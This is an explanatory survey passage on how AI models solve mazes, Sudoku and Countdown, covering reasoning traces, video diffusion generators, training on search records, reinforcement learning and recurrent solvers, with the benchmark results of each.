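Written reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.5's score on maze pictures, but a model trained on mazes may not need much of it. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which at first solved under 10% of 4×4 mazes. They prepared 8,000 worked examples in each of four styles:

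- Directions in words, with explanations.
- Picture coordinates with explanations, including some wrong turns and corrections.
- Coordinates and explanations, with a line drawn on the picture as the route grows.
- The bare route as a list of cells.

After learning from the examples, each version practised on further mazes and received a reward for valid routes. All four eventually solved every training maze, which ranged from 4×4 to 6×6. The version that drew its route needed about half as many practice steps as the one that used words, but ended up no better on larger, unfamiliar mazes. The version that gave only the route learned faster still.

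Du and colleagues also compared the bare-route and drawing versions on harder tests of generalisation. One test moved from 6×6 to 7×7 mazes. In another, the models saw examples up to 6×6, practised on 7×7 to 9×9, and then attempted 10×10. The bare-route version did better on both tests. The researchers suggest that it learned general habits such as following corridors and backtracking from dead ends. But a bare route cannot include a failed attempt, so any backtracking would have to happen inside the network.

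Long reasoning may still be useful on mazes, because this result comes from a small model that had thousands of chances to practise on small mazes. GPT-5.5 had no such training before it was tested on MazeBench's pictures, so it may need to work out in writing what a trained model does automatically. Longer worked examples may also teach a model habits of wording that don't carry over to bigger mazes.

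Drawing hasn't made much difference in other tests either. *SketchVLM* (2026) asked models to trace a given route on a maze and decide whether it reached the goal without crossing a wall. Two models using its drawing method were right 98.0% and 92.8% of the time, nearly the same as without drawing. The lines still helped people see where a model thought the route went wrong. Two other models, trained to draw while reasoning, scored 50.8% and 62.5%, where guessing would get 50%.

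In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested models that can generate pictures as they reason. One task was Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way so a red car can leave a car park. The versions of Gemini that can generate pictures generally did no better than the versions that reasoned only in text.

Part of the reason is that mistakes build up from one generated picture to the next. But the models also had trouble using pictures. When Zeller and colleagues supplied correct pictures of every step, results improved a great deal on a task about fitting shapes together, but on some other tasks the models still did no better than chance. Two models that answer only in text, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, matched people on Rush Hour when they received the cars' exact positions as numbers.

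Du and colleagues' drawings showed the route so far, and *SketchVLM* used routes that were already complete. No model in these experiments crossed out dead ends as it searched for a route. Doing so could help more, because it would give the model a record of dead ends, which its written reasoning often lacks.

### How a video generator shows a route

A video generator receives a picture of the puzzle and an instruction, such as "Move the green dot to the flag without crossing a wall." It produces a short clip in which the dot moves through the maze, a chess piece slides to a new square, or a digit appears in a Sudoku cell. A program or a person then checks the clip.

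Many of these generators are diffusion models. They begin with random noise for the whole clip and remove it in steps, working on all the frames together. At each step, the model's current guess at the finished video is

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ, t)

where xₜ is the partly noisy video, t is the noise level (from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean video), and v is the network's estimate of the direction from the clean video to the noise. Researchers can turn this guess into pictures and see what the model is planning to show.

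The order of the frames therefore differs from the order of the computation. A model reasoning in text writes a failed attempt first and can use it when writing the next one, but a video diffusion model generates the frames showing the wrong turn and those showing the correction at the same time.

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied when a video model's route through a maze is set. They tested Wan2.2-14B on mazes in which an elf must reach a gift without falling into a lake. After 5 of the 40 noise-removal steps, the pattern of movement on 4×4 mazes was 93% similar to that in the finished video, and the remaining steps mostly sharpened the picture.

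The researchers also added fresh noise to partly finished videos and let the model continue. On their measure, the new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25%, compared with 68% for routes in videos that began from different noise. The starting noise therefore largely determined the route.

*Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Sora 2 backtracked reliably in mazes. But a dot that enters a dead end and turns round may be following a route that already included the detour. If a diffusion model were really searching, one route would more likely replace another while the model removed noise. Newman and colleagues mostly found that a single route stayed in place during that process.

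Their evidence has limits. The network may compare routes during the first few steps, before its guess is clear enough to read. Routes also took longer to settle on larger mazes. The study covered two openly available models, so Sora 2 might work differently.

### Trying several videos

Running a video generator several times is a form of trial and error in which the search happens outside the model. Each run starts from new random noise and produces a candidate video, and a checker keeps one that works.

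If a model settles on its route early, finishing every video wastes computation. Newman and colleagues stopped each video after a few noise-removal steps, had a program score its rough route, and finished only the videos with the most promising routes. 400 steps are enough to finish 10 videos, or to score 73 rough routes and finish the video with the best one.

Some mazes were still too long for a single clip. Success depended strongly on route length and hardly at all on the number of lakes. Wan2.2 usually solved mazes with routes of up to 9 steps, but it solved fewer than 10% of those with routes of 13 or more. The researchers therefore chained clips, using the last frame of one as the start of the next. The table gives the share of mazes solved in at least one of two finished attempts.

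| Method, Wan2.2-14B | Steps | 4×4 | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every video | 400 | 86.8% | 43.6% | 22.1% | 9.9% |
| Finish only promising routes | 400 | 98.7% | 55.1% | 33.8% | 19.7% |
| Promising routes, chained clips | 1,200 | 98.7% | 88.5% | 46.8% | 22.5% |

Chaining had three times the budget, so not all of its advantage comes from longer routes. It helped most on routes of 10 to 13 steps, where clip length was the obvious problem. Success on those routes rose from 16.4% with promising routes alone to 67.3% with chaining.

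The checking program had the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes, and an ordinary search program could have used them to solve the mazes directly. The method is therefore more useful for studying video models than for solving mazes. It also never backtracks. After each round, it continues from the valid position closest to the gift, and it stops if no clip makes progress, so it could fail when the route first has to lead away from the gift. *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) applies backtracking to video generation, including in mazes where a dot must collect several keys before going to a door.

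A checker for videos must also check that the puzzle hasn't changed. When a route was too long for the clip, Wan2.2 sometimes moved the gift next to the elf, or produced a second elf near the gift while the original stayed where it was. A checker that tested only for an elf beside a gift would accept both kinds of video.

### What video generators can solve

In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues argued in a study of Google's Veo 3 that video models could solve visual problems, including simple mazes, without training for each one. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) describes the study's maze collection, which has 50 mazes each at 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9, and 40 with curved paths. Later work, including a study by Newman and colleagues, followed Wiedemer and colleagues in reporting pass@k, which counts a maze as solved if any of k generated videos succeeds.

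Deng's tests from December 2025 produced much higher scores than other tests from the same period, mainly because the puzzles were tiny. Sora 2 solved 87% of the mazes, which were 3×3, and 73% of the chess problems, which were all mate in one. Veo 3.0 solved every Sudoku, but each was a 3×3 grid with one number missing, so solving it required only one deduction and no guessing.

There were also only 15 puzzles of each kind. In chess, Sora 2 solved every problem with a mate along the back row and none with a knight fork. Veo 3.0, Veo 3.1 and the other three models solved no chess problems. Sora 2 may have recognised a few common mating patterns, which doesn't require trying out moves.

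*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used larger puzzles and stricter rules. Its set has 240 mazes at three difficulty levels and 300 Sudokus in 4×4 and 9×9 sizes. A program checked the videos frame by frame, and a single altered clue or crossed wall counted as a failure.

| Model | Answer format | Mazes solved | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Video | 3.67% | 0% |
| Sora 2 | Video | 0% | 0% |
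| Wan 2.2 | Video | 0% | 0% |
| Nano-banana Pro | Picture | 9.17% | 7.00% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text | 59.33% | 63.75% |

Puzzle size can't explain all of the difference for Sora 2, because it also failed the 3×3 grids among Cai and colleagues' easy mazes. Different scoring probably explains much of the rest. Deng compared the last frame with a picture of the solution, so a video could pass even if the dot had crossed a wall on the way. The two sets of mazes also looked different and came with different instructions. Scoring Deng's videos with the frame-by-frame program would show how many of the successes followed the rules throughout.

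The answer format also partly explains why video models score lower than text models. A text model only has to name the route, while a video model also has to keep every wall in place for hundreds of frames, and it fails if one wall shifts, even if the route is right. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the video models couldn't produce valid solutions, but weaker evidence that they couldn't find a route.

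On Rush Hour, however, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 never did better than random moves, even when Zeller and colleagues ignored small visual faults and considered only the order in which the cars first moved. Each Veo video cost $3.20, over 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5, which did about as well.

By late 2026, video models could also learn from worked examples in the prompt. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and the independently developed Seedance 2.5 on 9×9 mazes. Because video models do better with lifelike scenes, each maze was shown as realistic hedges seen from above, with a person walking through them. The more solved mazes Omni saw, the more its routes overlapped with the correct ones, and with five examples the improvement was too large to be likely by chance. Seedance improved at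 first and then got worse, perhaps because it mixed up the mazes' layouts or because each maze took up less of the picture.

Overlap is an easier standard than solving, because a route that follows the correct path most of the way and then crosses a hedge still gets a good overlap score. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that sampling many videos helped more when worked examples were provided, but they tested this on a colour-changing task, not on mazes, and chose the best video by comparing each one with the known answer.

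Researchers have also begun to train video generators with automatic checks. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses computer-generated mazes with known shortest routes, so a program can tell whether the path in a video is connected and avoids the walls. The training rewards valid routes as well as realistic pictures.

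## Can a language model be trained to search better?

Training a model on records of a search, including the failed branches, can teach it to try a step, reject it and go back. On Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with any target number, a model trained on such records solved 51% of new problems, while a model trained only on solutions without failed branches solved 26%. However, the second kind of model can match the first, and sometimes beat it, if it makes many short attempts and a program picks out a correct one.

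### Turning a search into text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, so researchers have to write a search out as text before a model can learn from it. In the first section's example, the solver makes 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. A clean solution has three lines:

```
13 - 9 = 4
10 - 4 = 6
4 * 6 = 24
```

A depth-first record lists what the search program tried, in order. In a simplified format, part of it might look like this:

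```
numbers 4 9 10 13, target 24
try 4 + 9 = 13, left 10 13 13
  try 13 + 13 = 26, left 10 26
    try 26 - 10 = 16, not 24
    try 26 + 10 = 36, not 24
  back to 10 13 13
  ...
back to 4 9 10 13
try 13 - 9 = 4, left 4 4 10
  try 10 - 4 = 6, left 4 6
    try 4 * 6 = 24, goal reached
```

The indentation shows depth in the tree, and the dots stand for more failed branches. Each time the search goes back, the record repeats the numbers that are available again, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them.

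A model trained on clean solutions has no examples of recovering from a wrong step. If it starts with 4 + 9 = 13, it is in a position that never came up in training. A model trained on search records has many such examples, but it also learns to write wrong steps, and its outputs are much longer.

### Searchformer and Stream of Search

Two projects from early 2024 established the approach. One of them, *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), taught transformers to imitate A*, a route-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored, and next explores the one with the lowest sum of steps taken to reach it and estimated steps remaining.

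The researchers logged every A* action as a short line of tokens. The line `create 1 1 c2 c1`, for example, means that A* has added to its list the cell at (1, 1), which is two steps from the start and an estimated one step from the goal. Other lines mark cells as explored, and the last lines give the route. Some models learned from the full logs and others only from the routes.

The logs made the training texts about ten times as long, but models trained on logs needed far fewer examples. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the route-only models became much less accurate, while the models trained on logs remained accurate. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models trained on logs reproduced A*'s log without a single wrong token, even though the logs were often thousands of tokens long.

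Lehnert and colleagues then trained a model to search in fewer steps. The model generated 32 logs for each training puzzle in Sokoban, the box-pushing game. If the shortest log with an optimal solution was shorter than the original log, they used it to replace the original in the training data. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of test puzzles, with logs averaging 26.8% shorter than A*'s.

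A model of the same size trained only on solutions solved 86.8% of the puzzles optimally, and one about 17 times larger reached 92.2%. So on Sokoban, the logs mainly helped a small model perform like a large one. Searchformer's shorter logs also don't make it faster than A*, because it runs a neural network for every token.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used messier records. Twelve search programs, some depth-first and some breadth-first, attempted Countdown problems with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. The programs skipped branches that looked unpromising, so only 57% of the 500,000 records reached the target. One model with 250 million parameters learned from all the records, including the failures, while another of the same size learned from a clean solution to every problem.

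The model trained on records solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, and the other solved 25.73%, even though the first was trained on only about 285,000 correct solutions and the second on 500,000. The first model also had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the numbers itself, and it made about two arithmetic mistakes per search. But it could write up to 4,096 tokens while searching for an answer, far more than the other model, which wrote one short solution.

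The researchers improved the search model further by having it attempt training problems and learn from its own successes, which added about five percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short searches added about six. The improved models could go beyond the searches they had copied. They solved around 36% of a sample of problems that the programs had failed on when they produced the records, and about 4% of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve.

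The length of the records limits both methods. A Countdown search with five numbers can take 60,000 tokens, so Gandhi and colleagues used four. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Gandhi's team also kept records short by using searches that miss some solutions.

### Teaching a model when to go back

A full record of a search contains many wrong steps, and ordinary training teaches the model to write those too. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method called self-backtracking. Half of their training examples are solutions with no wrong steps. Each of the others has a correct beginning, one wrong step and a special token that means "go back".

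In the example above, the correct beginning could be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The wrong step could be 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 and can't lead to 24. The model should then output the backtrack token. For a pair of examples from one puzzle, the training loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x) − log p(b | x, y′, e)

where x is the puzzle, y is the clean solution, y′ is the correct beginning, e is the wrong step and b is the backtrack token. Training lowers L by raising these three probabilities. No term rewards the model for predicting e, so it learns to recognise a wrong step without learning to make one.

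To solve a puzzle, the model samples N continuations. A program takes some of those that end in the backtrack token, removes the last step from each, and has the model continue from there. The program then returns the complete answer that the model gives the highest average probability per token.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Countdown with Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. These are the results for the version with 1 billion parameters, on familiar targets with new sets of numbers:

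| Training and method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Clean solutions, one answer | 28.6% |
| Best of 8 answers, chosen by a separate model | 41.3% |
| Backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9% |
| Backtracking examples, 32 samples, no going back | 70.7% |
| Backtracking examples, 32 samples, going back once | 73.5% |

The gain over clean training is about 45 points, but backtracking accounts for only 3 of them. Nearly all the rest came from sampling 32 continuations and setting aside those the model had marked as mistaken, so the backtrack token was most useful for detecting mistakes. The comparison with a single answer is also uneven, because sampling 32 continuations takes more compute.

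Finally, the researchers collected the correct solutions that the search had found and trained the model to write them directly. After three rounds, it solved 79.6% of problems without searching, in an average of 34 tokens. For comparison, they report 55.5% and 3,160 tokens for Stream of Search, which used a smaller model trained from scratch.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. The original Searchformer tests counted a maze as solved if any of 64 outputs was right, so they trained their own model with Searchformer's method and scored single answers. On 30×30 mazes, the model solved 50.8% when trained on clean routes, 88.1% with Searchformer's method, using about 8,000 tokens, and 95.6% after three rounds of self-backtracking, using 256 tokens. On these tasks, search was more useful for producing training data than for solving each new puzzle.

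### Sudoku with as few guesses as possible

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, used the same 42-million-parameter design as Shah and colleagues' Sudoku model. Shah and colleagues had improved their model by putting the easiest cells first, but its training records contained no guesses. The new records alternate between deduction and guessing:

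1. Fill every cell that naked and hidden singles can settle.
2. If blanks remain, write a token saying that the rules have run out, then a number for the guess level, and guess a digit.
3. Apply the rules again, and make a deeper guess if they run out again.
4. If a cell has no possible digit, write a dead-end token, return to the latest guess and try another digit in the same cell.

Each move is a single token, so 473 means a 3 in row 4, column 7. Several moves are often equally valid, and standard training would count all but one of them as wrong. The researchers instead used the loss

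L₂ = −Σ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over all valid next moves and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to move i.

The model solved 98.9% of a large collection of ordinary Sudokus, compared with 67.2% for Shah and colleagues' model. Much of that gap comes from puzzles that require guessing, which Shah and colleagues left out of their training set. On the puzzles that their seven strategies can solve, the scores were 99.5% and 87.2%.

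#### Choosing the right guess

Giannoulis and colleagues then tried a second method without backtracking. The model makes one guess and applies the simple rules. If that doesn't finish the puzzle, it starts again from the same point with no memory of the failed guess. This works only if the puzzle has a "backdoor", meaning a digit that allows the simple rules to fill in everything else. Nearly all random Sudokus have one, and the method solved 99.8% of them, slightly more than the version that could backtrack through several guesses.

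A correct digit isn't always a backdoor, so the model has to learn which guesses are useful. If it gives the backdoors a total probability P, each try succeeds with probability P, and the expected number of tries is 1/P. The researchers therefore trained the model to minimise

L₁ = 1 / Σ pᵢ

where the sum now runs over the backdoors.

Suppose a puzzle has four backdoors. A model that gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.01 each needs about 1.08 tries on average, while a model that gives each of the four 0.2 needs 1.25. L₁ is correctly lower for the first model, but L₂ is lower for the second (6.4 against 13.9) because it includes a large penalty for any valid move given a low probability, even when one good move is enough.

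In the tests, the median number of guesses was 1.5 with L₁ and 2.2 with L₂. Choosing a blank cell at random and filling in its correct digit would take a median of 2.3 guesses, since many correct digits aren't backdoors. The model trained with L₁ had therefore learned which guesses would settle the rest of the puzzle.

The method suits ordinary Sudokus much better than those in Sudoku-Extreme, many of which probably need more than one guess.

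### Learning from the model's own mistakes

In the methods so far, a program generates the mistakes in the training examples, and these may differ from the mistakes the model really makes. *Search, Fail, Recover* describes Pyligent, a method from July 2026 that trains a model on its own failed branches.

The model first learns from correct solutions, which gives it a reasonable chance of proposing valid steps. It then continues from various points in those solutions while a program checks each step. When a branch fails, the program finds where the branch left the correct path and creates an example that trains the model to return there. The starting points are near the end of each solution at first, where few steps remain, and gradually move towards the beginning.

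When the trained model backtracks, a program deletes the failed branch from the model's text and can add a short note on what went wrong. Deletion alone could lead the model to repeat the mistake, and the notes improved results on 4×4 Sudoku. This improvement fits Feng, Kempe and colleagues' results with summaries of failed branches.

Each row below compares two copies of the same small Qwen3 model. In the hidden graph task, the model sees only the exits from its current position and must find the goal. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.

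| Task | Correct steps only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest level | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The biggest gain came on the hidden graph, where a wrong move often becomes apparent only after the model has made it. Training only on successful routes gives a model no examples of what to do after a wrong move.

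On Blocksworld, better backtracking explains only a small part of the 21-point gain. Only 14.4% of Pyligent's backtracks there left a mistaken branch and returned to the last position before the first mistake, compared with 47.7% on the hidden graph. Pyligent solved nearly 700 Blocksworld problems that the other model didn't, and backtracking helped with just over 11% of them. The other successes probably came from better forward steps, since the exploration had also added many valid continuations to the training data.

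Better backtracks also didn't guarantee more solved puzzles, because a model that returns to the right place still has to choose a better step from there. With longer training on failed branches from 4×4 Sudoku, the quality of the backtracks improved but the solve rate usually fell.

### Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward

The methods above mostly give a model text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. With a rule-based reward, the score comes from fixed rules rather than another model. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such a reward, giving 0.1 points for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format and 0.9 for a correct answer.

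This reward doesn't specify how to search. If the model solves a puzzle after abandoning a bad branch, training reinforces the whole attempt, including the step where it went back. But one score covers thousands of tokens, so training also reinforces any useless steps in a successful attempt.

Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from. When Cai and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Sudoku this way, its reward stayed at 0.1. The model had learned the format but never found a correct grid, so the scores did not show which attempts were closer to a solution.

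The researchers solved this problem by first training the models on worked examples with a fixed number of wrong turns. After each wrong turn, the example went back to the last valid choice. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the models solved after reinforcement learning. In ARC-1D, the solver has to find the rule that transforms a row of cells.

| Backtracks per example | ARC-1D, Qwen 3B | Countdown, Qwen 3B | Sudoku, Qwen 3B | Sudoku, Qwen 7B | Sudoku, Llama 3B |
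|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 60.8 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 84.8 | 32.4 | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

The best number of backtracks per training example was zero for ARC-1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. Too many backtracks noticeably hurt performance on Countdown, perhaps because the examples taught the model to take unnecessary wrong turns. The smaller Qwen model scored zero on Sudoku with one backtrack and with ten, but these scores look more like failed training runs than an effect of the number of backtracks, so the exact best number for Sudoku is uncertain.

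### Why some models gain more than others

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. Qwen's score rose as its checking and backtracking became more common, while Llama hardly developed either habit. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts.

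To test this, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a small amount of training on Countdown examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Its score stayed at 30% to 35% when the reasoning in the examples was empty or was meaningless filler as long as the useful examples, so longer outputs couldn't explain the improvement.

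Llama improved as much when all the first-stage examples showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer as it had with correct examples. The first stage needed to get the model to check its results and change course. It didn't need to teach the answers, because the reward later picked out the attempts that worked.

The content of the examples may still matter, because a failed Countdown attempt can contain plenty of correct arithmetic and sensible checks. The test also covers only one game, in which checking a result takes a single comparison with the target.

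Models can also learn the habits from mathematical texts other than Countdown examples. In another experiment, the researchers selected texts that contained the habits, had a model rewrite the texts as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved on Countdown about as much as Qwen did. Training on similar texts without the habits helped little.

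### One long search or many short attempts?

A model trained on search records writes much more than one trained on clean solutions. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same computation would be better used for many short attempts. They trained one model on records of depth-first searches and another on only the successful path from each record. The first model wrote one long search, while the second wrote many separate solutions, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct.

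With the same amount of computation, a model can generate more tokens in many short attempts than in one long search. It computes each new token from all the earlier ones in the same text, so part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. One search of 4,096 tokens involves about 8.4 million pairs of tokens, while 16 attempts of 256 tokens each involve about 0.5 million.

On Countdown, the short attempts won at every budget. On Sudoku, the long search won. Qin and colleagues found two reasons for the Countdown result:

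- **The search model copied an inefficient search.** It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the depth-first program. The other model had no failed branches to copy and solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Making the search model larger didn't help on Countdown, because its training records solved only 57% of the problems.
- **The records spelled out too much.** When the researchers left out one step of each branch, so that the model had to do it internally, it solved 124 of 200 problems, up from 102. That made it about as good as the short attempts.

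The Sudoku result seems to depend on the depth of the search tree. A Countdown solution with four numbers takes three steps, while these Sudokus had 50 to 60 blanks. When the researchers joined two Countdown problems into one longer one, the advantage of short attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten extra cells of each Sudoku, the advantage of the long search shrank for the larger of two models, but the results for the smaller one were unclear.

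#### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning on Countdown helped the search model at every budget. Its solve rate rose to nearly 70%, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and it made different mistakes from the program. The model trained on clean solutions solved about 42% of problems on its first attempt, much more than before. But its attempts became more alike, so extra attempts helped less than they had before.

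*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives theoretical results that agree with the large gain for models that can backtrack. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't take a model's search beyond what it could already do. The clean-solution model fits this account, since it mostly learned to solve on the first attempt problems it could already solve within 64. The search model fits less well because it outperformed the searches it had been trained to copy.

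#### When each approach works better

Suppose a puzzle requires ten guesses between two options, with only one correct combination. A solver that guesses at random and starts again after each failure needs 1,024 attempts on average. A solver that backtracks needs only about 15 guesses if it can tell immediately when a guess is wrong, because it keeps the earlier correct guesses. If it can tell only after all ten guesses, it has to try about 512 combinations on average, half as many as the random solver.

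A long search is therefore most useful when a solution depends on many uncertain choices and the model can detect mistakes early. Short attempts work well when there are few such choices, or when a problem has several solutions, as many Countdown problems do.

The number of steps alone can be misleading. Ordinary Sudokus have more than 50 blanks, yet Giannoulis and colleagues' model solved almost all of them by making one guess and restarting if it failed. It could fill in the other cells by deduction, so only one choice was uncertain. Qin and colleagues used similar puzzles, but each of their model's short attempts had to get every guess and deduction right.

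Short attempts also need a reliable checker. When Qin and colleagues took the most common answer among many Countdown attempts instead of checking each one, the result was about as good as a single attempt. A long search has a similar problem, because the model has to recognise its own mistakes to know when to go back.

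## Can a network revise its answer without writing out its reasoning?

A recurrent solver can revise its answer without writing out its reasoning. It keeps a draft answer internally and runs it through the same layers many times, so later updates can change digits chosen in earlier ones. The best of these solvers has only 800,000 parameters and solves 99.988% of Sudoku-Extreme, while GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a small sample. But each solver handles only the kind of puzzle in its training data, and some fail completely on a smaller Sudoku.

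### Reusing the same layers

If x is the puzzle and zₖ is a recurrent solver's internal state after k updates, then

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, x)

where f is the same small block of layers every time. The state is a list of numbers for each cell, and a final layer can turn it into digits at any point. The training examples contain only puzzles and solutions, so the network has to develop its own intermediate states.

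*Equilibrium Reasoners* turned an ordinary network into a recurrent solver one change at a time and tested each version on Sudoku-Extreme. Each row below adds a change to the row above.

| Network | Parameters | Layer blocks run per puzzle | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 different blocks, each used once | 105.6 million | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, reused 21 times | 5 million | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
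| 16 times as many updates, with corrections along the way | 5 million | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| Two states updated at different rates | 5 million | 672 | 99.3% | 76.5% |
| Moving on early from solved training puzzles | 5 million | 672 | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The first two networks are equally deep, so depth can't explain the difference between 2.6% and 32.6%. The network with 42 different blocks solved nearly all its training puzzles but almost no new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training puzzles. Reusing the same blocks probably makes memorising harder, because a single update has to be useful at every stage of the solution.

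The biggest gain came from running the network for longer and correcting it along the way. After each stretch of updates, the training program compares the current draft with the solution and adjusts the weights. The network then continues from the same draft, so it is trained to improve its own unfinished and partly wrong answers.

### Which parts of the early models mattered

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Wang and colleagues introduced together with Sudoku-Extreme, has two small transformers, one fast and one slow. The fast one updates its state twice, then the slow one updates its state once. The model runs this cycle twice per round for 16 rounds per puzzle, which adds up to 384 layers. Wang and colleagues based the two speeds on ideas about how the brain works.

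Updating at two speeds helped the model much less than correcting it over several rounds. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes an analysis by ARC Prize on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Correcting the model over several rounds raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Deng and colleagues built a version without the two-speed design that solved 53.1% of Sudoku-Extreme, nearly as much as the original's 55.0%.

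Jolicoeur-Martineau's own Tiny Recursive Model has a single network with two layers. It keeps two states, the current answer y and some working notes z. The network updates z six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the notes, then updates y once from the answer and the notes. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. With 5 million parameters, it solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part at a time:

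| Change to the Tiny Recursive Model | Sudoku-Extreme solved |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Attention between cells, in place of fixed connections | 74.7% |
| One state in place of separate y and z | 71.9% |
| Training signal through only the last two updates | 56.5% |

The last row tests a training shortcut from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. In training, an error signal travels backwards through the computation to show how each weight should change. That model sends the signal through only the last two updates, which is justified if the state has stopped changing by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the state is still changing, and sending the signal through all seven updates of the last sequence gained 31 points.

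It is less clear why a two-layer network beats a four-layer one. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when trained on only 1,000 puzzles, but has no theory to support this. The best design also depends on the puzzle. On Maze-Hard, the version with fixed connections solved no mazes, while the one with attention solved 85.3%.

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) tested how much repeated rounds contribute by stopping trained networks after different numbers of rounds. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 2.0% of Sudoku-Extreme after one round, 49.4% after four and 63.5% after 16. The attention version of the Tiny Recursive Model solved 2.5%, 55.5% and 72.0% after the same numbers of rounds. The weights were the same each time, so the gains came from revising the draft. Going from 16 to 128 rounds helped much less,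 raising the two models' scores to 68.2% and 79.8%.

The scores for these two models also vary between papers because research teams train their own copies or use different versions. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

### When a network settles on the wrong answer

More rounds don't help if the network has settled on a wrong grid. *Equilibrium Reasoners* describes this with attractors, which are states that nearby states move towards as the updates repeat. A puzzle may have one attractor for the correct grid and others for wrong ones. Extra rounds help if the network is still moving towards the correct attractor, but if it has settled into a wrong one, it has to start again from a different state.

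The size of the next change shows how settled a network is:

r = ‖f(z, x) − z‖

A small r means that another update would barely alter the state. It doesn't mean that the answer is right.

The researchers made two changes to the training of a Tiny Recursive Model. They started each run from a random state instead of a fixed one, and added a little noise to every update. This raised the solve rate on Maze-Unique, the set of mazes with only one solution, from 44.9% to 82.2%. On Sudoku-Extreme, the gain was only from 84.8% to 86.4%. They then gave the trained network more rounds and more starting points:

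| Rounds per run | Runs per puzzle | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

These runs are independent, so one of their 128 answers has to be chosen. When the network had been trained with random starts and noise, picking the run with the smallest r worked better than a majority vote. In the unmodified model, majority voting could do better, because some runs settled firmly on wrong grids. Choosing by r would be most useful on problems that, unlike Sudoku, have no reliable way to check an answer.

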